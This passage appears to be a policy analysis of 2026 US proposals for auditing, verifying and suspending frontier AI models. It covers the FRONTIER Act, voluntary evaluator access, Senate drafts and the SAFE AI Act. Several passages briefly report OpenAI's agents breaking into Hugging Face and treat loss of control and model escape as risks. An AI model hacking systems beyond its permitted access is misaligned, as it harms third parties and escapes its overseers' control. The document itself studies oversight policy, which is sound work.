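| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Under Secretary, and report on risks from internal use |
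| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Keep a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

Larkfield's planned run would cost well under $1 billion. If that were most of its spending, Larkfield would be in the lowest tier and no outsider would have to examine it. If Larkfield had spent $1.2 billion and earned $60 million, it would need an annual audit. Only the biggest companies would deal with a licensed verifier.

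Spending alone would have been a better test than revenue for a law about catastrophic risk. A laboratory with $15 billion of investors' money and no product would have no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier however powerful its model. It would use that model internally, where the public is least able to see what happens.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a rival matched Larkfield's model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties, and only Congress could change that. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, by contrast, the agency could tighten rules more easily than loosen them.

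### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

A large developer would have to write a framework that covers, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights, and responds to incidents. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. The auditor's report would have to explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls, much as SB 1047 would have required.

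A company with an undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance audit. The bill would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also give the IVOs the harder task of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for internal use and for release.

"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Marcus had proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At 6 percent the expected loss is $60 billion, and it fails.

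Nobody can currently measure the probability of disaster to within a few percentage points. The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer will be the main source of estimates. A company that persuaded its verifier to expect $100 billion in benefits would also pass with a 6 percent chance of disaster. The test also allows a higher chance of disaster for more profitable models, since their measurable benefits tend to be larger.

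The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Information that people can find elsewhere in similar form does not count, so the definition includes the baseline comparison that Guha and colleagues had wanted.

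### How a verifier gets and loses its license

An organization that wants to be an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. It would cover:

- the benchmarks and methods the organization would use, and how it would keep them up to date;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that a developer had taken it;
- its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation. No honest applicant could meet that standard if it were read literally, because there is no agreed test of safety for general-purpose models. The Under Secretary would probably accept a merely reasonable plan. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

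A verifier would lose its license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in ways that impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if it broke its other duties under the bill. It would also lose the license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

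This rule rewards a verifier for putting problems in writing. A firm that had warned OpenAI in writing could keep its license after an accident, while a firm that had said nothing would lose it. But the rule depends on someone discovering the failure, and failures that lead to catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for a decade before one exposed it. A verifier could also protect itself by recommending so many corrections that the developer couldn't tell which mattered.

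Under the bill, very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the date on which the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work. An Under Secretary who disliked the law could therefore keep this duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. Congress would learn about the shortage from the Government Accountability Office's annual reports on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

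### What a verifier may see

IVOs would get timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. The annual compliance auditors would get much the same. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June draft would also have given auditors access to staff. With access to personnel, an IVO could ask the engineer who ran a test what happened, while S. 2938 would not let officials require interviews.

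The access clause does not mention weights, source code or training data. "Systems" and "all other information" probably include them when an assessment needs them. But the bill's preemption section would bar states from making developers open certain things to auditors, including model weights, training data and source code. A company's lawyers could argue that Congress named the weights there and deliberately left them out of the access clause. Copying the list into the access clause would prevent that argument.

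Developers could impose security rules on the compliance auditor, such as requiring it to review materials on the company's premises and limiting its ability to take notes or to copy or remove anything. Their rules for IVOs would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw.

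Refusing access could cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day. A 30-day refusal would cost at most $30 million, or 0.3 percent of the $10 billion a company must have spent to be in this tier. A company might well pay that to keep a secret. It would probably worry more about the note in the IVO's report, which the Under Secretary and the public would both read.

The FRONTIER Act gives government officials no comparable right to enter a data center, question staff or test a model. Officials would see a company's weights only if a verifier had obtained the weights and they were among the materials supporting its report. This avoids much of the danger of putting several companies' models in one government office, but officials could not easily check whether a verifier had looked in the right places.

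### What would reach the Commerce Department

An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so once a report was finished, the developer could not ask for softer wording before officials saw it. Within 14 days the developer would describe its response to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate, and by day 30 the developer would send the Under Secretary a report that included that opinion.

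An IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report if it learned that an earlier finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained an unexpected ability. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check on corrections or follow up an incident. Officials could request the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the IVO and the developer would both have to keep for at least five years. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the assessment reports and could sue developers over violations. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had left open whether states would share the federal body's evidence.

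Developers would provide some information directly. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer would summarize the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally. Developers would also report critical safety incidents, which include theft of weights and loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as loss of control, although it almost certainly caused far less damage than the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.

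Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement of their owners, offices and contacts. Developing or operating a frontier model without one would be unlawful and carry a fine of $10,000 a day. This is legally a registration requirement rather than a license because the Under Secretary does not approve the statement. Material that officials receive under the IVO provisions would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, an exemption that S. 2938 lacks.

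### Suspending a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The power would cover every developer above the compute threshold, so the Secretary could stop Larkfield's run even if Larkfield had never dealt with an IVO.

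Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on day 58 of Larkfield's 116 days of training. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. Larkfield would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If both used all their time, the decision would come five days before the provisional order lapsed on its 45th day.

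To keep the model off, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force. The final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Larkfield's chips could therefore stand idle for 135 days before the first renewal, longer than the whole training run. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

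A suspension order would normally also cover models made by modifying the suspended one, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them. It would do little about a model whose weights the developer had published, since most people who had downloaded them would be acting independently.

Until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The government would have to prove its case at a hearing that its own department ran. The Secretary would have a good deal of power for six weeks, which seems reasonable for an imminent disaster if the Secretary uses it honestly. Under the bill, no official, including the president, could use any other procedure to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

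### Between a bad report and an emergency

Under the July bill, an IVO's criticism falls well short of a suspension. If a verifier finds, for example, that a very large developer's monitoring misses half of its internal use of a model, and recommends a fix, the developer must describe what it will do. If it proposes too little, the verifier will record that in its opinion, giving officials a paper trail. But the bill does not make release depend on a favorable opinion, and its list of punishable violations does not clearly include refusing to make the correction.

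The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill required audits before a deployment permit, so an unsatisfied auditor could delay a release. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors instead chose disclosure, backed by an emergency power. Fathom supported the FRONTIER Act but asked that the government have more tools to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Trahan moved toward this in a November 19 release, carried by Targeted News Service, in which she announced a section-by-section summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later. The revised bill would let the government issue corrective orders requiring a company to fix a problem before it became an emergency. It would also let the government assign evaluators and guarantee them access.

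Corrective orders would make the verifier's recommendations matter much more, which would also give developers more reason to contest findings and to lobby the verifier in advance. The July bill already contains a right of access, with fines for refusing it, so the value of guaranteed access depends on the final wording. A definite list of materials and a minimum period for testing would improve on the existing right.

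The revision might also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build its own successors with few people involved, which neither kind of audit was designed to cover.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they examine

A developer that hires its own examiner can also replace it. If six very large developers were split evenly among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. Its staff would know this when deciding how to phrase a finding, even if nobody offered a bribe or made a threat.

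Environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) reported a two-year experiment in which some plants instead received randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central pool, whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then cut their pollution.

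Smoke is easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so the experiment doesn't show how much assignment would help with AI. Lenient auditors in Gujarat had to report a false reading, whereas an AI verifier can be lenient without writing anything false, for example by choosing a weak test. That probably makes the incentive problem harder. Back-checks would also be more expensive, because an official would have to repeat an assessment instead of a reading.

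The FRONTIER Act's protections are uneven. In the annual compliance audit, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they do not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. IVOs have the more important job, but the bill leaves such protections for them to the Under Secretary, who would have to set conflict-of-interest rules and require reports on their funding.

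Under the FRONTIER Act, lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its obligations and all applicable regulations could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of willful misconduct. Ball had proposed protecting developers from lawsuits as a reward for volunteering, but the act would protect the IVOs instead.

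Without immunity, few competent firms might apply for a license, because a small firm could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions of dollars. But a cap on damages would have achieved much the same while keeping careless verifiers partly liable. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its fines apply only to developers, so a dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

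American accounting had a similar problem. After Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board now checks the auditors' work. The Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment would allow similar checks if the office had the staff and money to use it. The bill provides neither, so this power is probably its weakest safeguard.

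Government assignment, as in Trahan's revision, addresses the incentive more directly. A verifier that could not lose a client by criticizing it would have less reason to go easy. But a developer would have to reveal its secrets to a firm it might not trust, and the assigned firm might lack expertise in the particular risk. The July bill's provision for specialist subcontractors would help with expertise. Even with assignment, a developer that paid its verifier directly could delay or dispute payment. A common fund, as in Gujarat, would prevent this. Some senators would go further and have government employees do the auditing.

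### Preemption of state audit laws

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people who deploy and use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" could be read to spare existing duties, but the bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose such duties, and its sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

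A state law that regulates auditors might survive, since the clause protects only developers from new duties. A scheme like Ball's might also survive because participation is voluntary. Illinois's audit duty would be the least likely to survive.

The bill sets no later date for preemption, so preemption would apparently begin on enactment, well before the federal system was running. Developers would not have to hire compliance auditors for a year. They would have longer to hire verifiers, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have a year after the first license was issued. That would take about 18 months even if licensing itself took no time, and the first report could come six months later. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state audit laws continue until the first federal assessments were complete.

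Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption language and the lack of whistleblower protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had already opposed the June draft in a letter, warning that companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court.

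One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. His bill on frontier models would have required safety plans, incident reports and protections for whistleblowers, but it died after the White House called it "unfixable". The FRONTIER Act would have displaced the bill's core duties for developers, though probably not its plan for protecting children who use chatbots. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia saying at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no time limit on preemption.

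Companies want one set of rules because following several is expensive. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the same event for a consistent national standard and said that conflicting duties burden smaller businesses most. His association has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument about small businesses is weaker for audits of frontier developers than for AI rules in general, since the FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion.

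Trahan's November version would replace this clause with what her summary calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. States could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose a state required a yearly audit of every frontier developer, while federal law required an assessment every six months, but only of very large developers. The state's rule would be stricter for a smaller developer such as Larkfield, and the federal rule would be stricter for OpenAI. A judge could compare the laws company by company, or require the state to drop its audit for companies that already had a federal verifier. The statute could settle this by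 letting one examination satisfy both laws when it checks what both require.

A floor would also take away much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law, because developers that accepted federal audits would still face any stronger state ones. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and that Congress might combine it with other AI measures for a floor vote in December. By the start of December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

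## Government testers and voluntary access in 2026

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would learn about the largest developers mainly from private verifiers. Other plans of 2026 would put government staff or outside evaluators in direct contact with the models, without requiring the developer to hold a license. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which prompted several of these plans. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

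Some of the plans are bills that Congress has not passed. The others are requests and promises already in effect, which companies can legally ignore.

### Review before release

The oldest of the voluntary arrangements, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, predates the attack. It asks frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models. Trump had revoked President Biden's compulsory reporting duty 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

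The order asks for at most thirty days, which is longer than the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. But a developer that handed over its model two days before showing it to partners would still have taken part. The review also comes late, because officials would first see Larkfield's model after 116 days of training, when Larkfield's own staff might already be using it.

The order is voluntary, so a developer that declines the review faces no penalty. Later in June, however, the administration gave developers a strong reason to cooperate by imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and by asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls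 at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

Officials who can take a product off the market this way can influence its developer without a licensing statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalizing what the administration already does.

If they are right, the result is a poor kind of license. A good statute would tell Larkfield what to submit, how long officials may take and where to appeal. Under the June arrangement, Larkfield would have to guess how officials would react if it declined, and a competitor with better connections in Washington might guess more accurately. The president can also end the review at any time.

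### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic and the work of OpenAI's four assessors can cover training and internal use, which a review just before release cannot. If one of Larkfield's monitors raised an alarm on day 58, an evaluator on the premises could read the log that afternoon and ask the engineer how she had responded.

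No statute requires either company to continue this access. A company that expelled its evaluators would face embarrassment and perhaps a contract dispute. It seems more likely that a company would reduce access quietly, by answering questions more slowly or holding its most sensitive meetings without the evaluator. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary business. OpenAI's limits on interviews with its staff already leave room for it.

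Evaluators also can't order a company to fix anything. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now directs a research group at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can warn the company and, if the agreement allows it, the public.

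### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the same safeguards. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

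The companies also promised controls to stop their models from hacking into other systems, so an auditor would have reason to examine the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is only "morally binding".

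Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did, and two auditors may examine different things. Their reports go to the board committee, and the accord gives officials no right to read them.

The administration has since put some pressure on the signatories. In early October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). An official can give such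 a warning without any legal power to demand the reports.

On December 3 members of the force met the signatories. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed there to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They would have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The first auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

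Even so, the companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, much sooner than licensed verifiers would have been available under the FRONTIER Act.

| Voluntary route | Access | Who can end it | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government review of a model, up to 30 days before partners get it | The developer or the president | No penalty under the order, though officials have restricted models by other means |
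| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at Anthropic, and a list of materials and conversations at OpenAI | The company | A broken public promise |
| White House accord | An auditor chosen by the company checks its safeguards | The company | White House displeasure, and possibly calls for a law |

### The Senate talks and the 45-day bill

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to agree on something stronger by revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. They published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays terms that Reuters obtained from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

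The draft would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also considered letting the secretary send government auditors to test products.

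Officials would learn much less from demanding proof than from visiting. Larkfield's lawyers would choose the documents that made the best case, while an auditor with access to the model could run tests that Larkfield had not thought of or had preferred not to run. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

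Courts would also find it hard to judge what is "reasonable". They often ask what other careful companies do, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they have tended to copy one another's safety practices. If none of them tests for a particular danger, a company that skips the test may look reasonable.

The government could also block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The block's effectiveness would depend largely on whether it stayed in force during the case. If a judge lifted the block on Larkfield's model and an appeals court restored it six months later, Larkfield could have published the weights in the meantime, and the government would no longer be able to control the model despite winning the case.

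Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would put the burden of going to court on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Only the department could act on that risk, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.

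Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The June export controls support him, since the administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market that month without first persuading a judge. They also suggest why Anthropic might want a judge involved, as a court would have been a useful check in June. But with a threshold this high, officials could do little about a model that is merely likely to cause serious harm.

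Another Senate proposal, the AI Safety Board bill, would require developers to give federal reviewers each model 45 days before release. The June order asks for at most 30 days, and compliance is voluntary. Under the bill, Larkfield's model would reach the public no sooner than day 161, unless reviewers began work before training ended. Developers also update their models often. If Larkfield finished a new version every 30 days and each one needed a 45-day review, the second version would be ready before the first was released. A workable law would have to exempt minor updates without letting companies describe major changes as minor.

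Cruz blocked that bill, and his talks with Thune and Klobuchar didn't produce a replacement. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the senators' bill the one most likely to lead to action that year but reported disagreement over how far it should go. By September 16 there was almost no chance of passing anything before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

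Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a narrower, bipartisan bill introduced in the meantime, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Under a disclosure law, officials receive a company's own account without a tester checking it.

### The SAFE AI Act

House members came closest to giving officials direct access to the models. On November 19, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could impose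 civil penalties and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

By December 4 the three had turned the outline into a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

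The draft covers internal deployment, which a 30-day or 45-day pre-release review would not. When Larkfield finished training on day 116, its staff could not start using the model for their work until the government's testers had examined it. Because the testers would work at the company, the government could do much of its testing without holding copies of several companies' weights.

If ten developers each hosted a team of eight testers, the government would have to recruit 80 people with skills that the developers also want. That is more than the 50 special hires that S. 5616 allowed. Testers who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views. Rotating them between companies would help, but they would then bring knowledge of one developer's secrets to its rivals.

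Hashim and colleagues also point to a power in the draft that would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. They conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, officials would have to compare successive models and see how much of the research the models were doing themselves. They could not learn this by testing one finished model, so enforcement would depend on having somebody inside the company.

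As under S. 5616, the secretary would have a veto rather than a licensing power. The veto is closer to a licensing power than the term suggests, because a model must also meet government standards before anyone uses it. A developer that broke the law would face civil penalties, and would also be liable for unintended actions its models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue under that liability provision.

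The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the first week of January 2027, the provisions on embedded evaluators would probably not apply until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

### The argument over compulsion

Trump's main argument against binding rules is competition with China. He has warned that strict regulation would slow American companies and let China close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's proposals. He also mocked the executives who asked for rules in September, asking when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In the accord, the administration and the companies put this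 view more positively, saying that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

Cruz was already objecting in 2025, when he urged Congress to repeat the light-touch approach it had taken to the internet in the 1990s and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. He took part in the September talks but described their subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

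Competition is a serious objection, but its force depends on how long a review takes and how far ahead American developers are. If they lead by six months, a 45-day review would use up at most a quarter of that lead, and less if developers ran their own safety tests at the same time. To protect the lead, Amodei wants Washington to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad, which would give American companies time to be careful. His company would profit from weaker Chinese rivals, so he has an interest in this argument, but it may still be right.

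A better argument for voluntary access is what it has already delivered. METR's evaluators got employee-like access without an act of Congress, and no federal law gives officials comparable access. Company staff may also tell a trusted evaluator things they would not tell an inspector without a lawyer present. Trusted evaluators can also change their methods in a week, while an agency may need a year to amend a rule.

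A weakness of voluntary access is that a company will find it easiest to grant when it has little to hide. Suppose Larkfield expects its model to earn $500 million in the first year, and a week before launch an evaluator discovers that the model can find and exploit flaws in banking software. The expected revenue now gives Larkfield a reason to dispute the finding, narrow the evaluator's access or launch before she finishes, which it did not have during the months when she was finding nothing. Only the risk to its reputation discourages it from interfering.

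A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies made this argument to Senate leaders on September 16. In its letter, which ARI (2026) posted, the coalition complained that the voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted mandatory, independent audits and government-written standards. Jacobs likewise said Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise.

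Voluntary commitments also miss companies that never make them. Larkfield did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon, which develops its own Nova models. Amodei, who did sign and who welcomed the accord, argued on November 30 that a single company abandoning its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
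- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to the companies.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Anthropic's own conduct is strong evidence on both sides. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which was probably expensive. But it plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require. A company that waits 90 days loses much less ground if its rivals must wait too, so anyone who thinks the longer wait is necessary has a good reason to want a law.

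Some critics thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and who said laws are better than blog posts. Bogen and her colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology warned instead, in a September paper, that industry could capture a testing regime or that the regime could protect incumbents. They also warned that companies' proposals mostly address catastrophes and may neglect civil rights.

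Compulsory access can also fail if the official who holds the power does not use it. The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft both depend on a commerce secretary who answers to the president, and Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. A secretary who shared that view could leave the emergency power unused. An automatic duty, such as delivering every model 45 days before release, would depend less on the secretary's views. Even then, models could go untested if nobody told the receiving office to test them.

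### December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by December 4. In January the decision passes to a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November.

Their options again include licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, with private verifiers doing the assessments. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework goes much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a public charter to operate, renewable every ten years, and that high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities. The framework is an outline and does not define "AI company".

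A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could still veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every Democrat voted for it. He thinks this would be hard at the present level of concern, or would require weakening the rules until they did little. He expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft, and suggests attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

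The broader bills had little Republican support, and Maloy was the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Some help may come from a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write bills and assess incidents as they happen. Party leaders had not decided which committee would handle the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had left open the possibility of a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions (Lau and colleagues).

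The voluntary accord will meanwhile produce its first results. If the companies keep to the dates they set on December 3, each signatory will have an outside auditor by the time the new Congress meets.

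## Constitutional objections to inspection and compelled disclosure

If the new Congress passes a licensing or audit law, developers will probably challenge it in court. They could argue that inspections are unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, that compulsory disclosure takes their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, and that requiring a permit to train or publish a model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. No court has ruled on a federal license for frontier AI because none exists, so lawyers on both sides have to reason from cases about gun dealers, hotels, pesticides, raisins and encryption software.

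### Entering a building

On September 11, 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the employees' work area at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a search warrant. He didn't, and Barlow refused to let him in.

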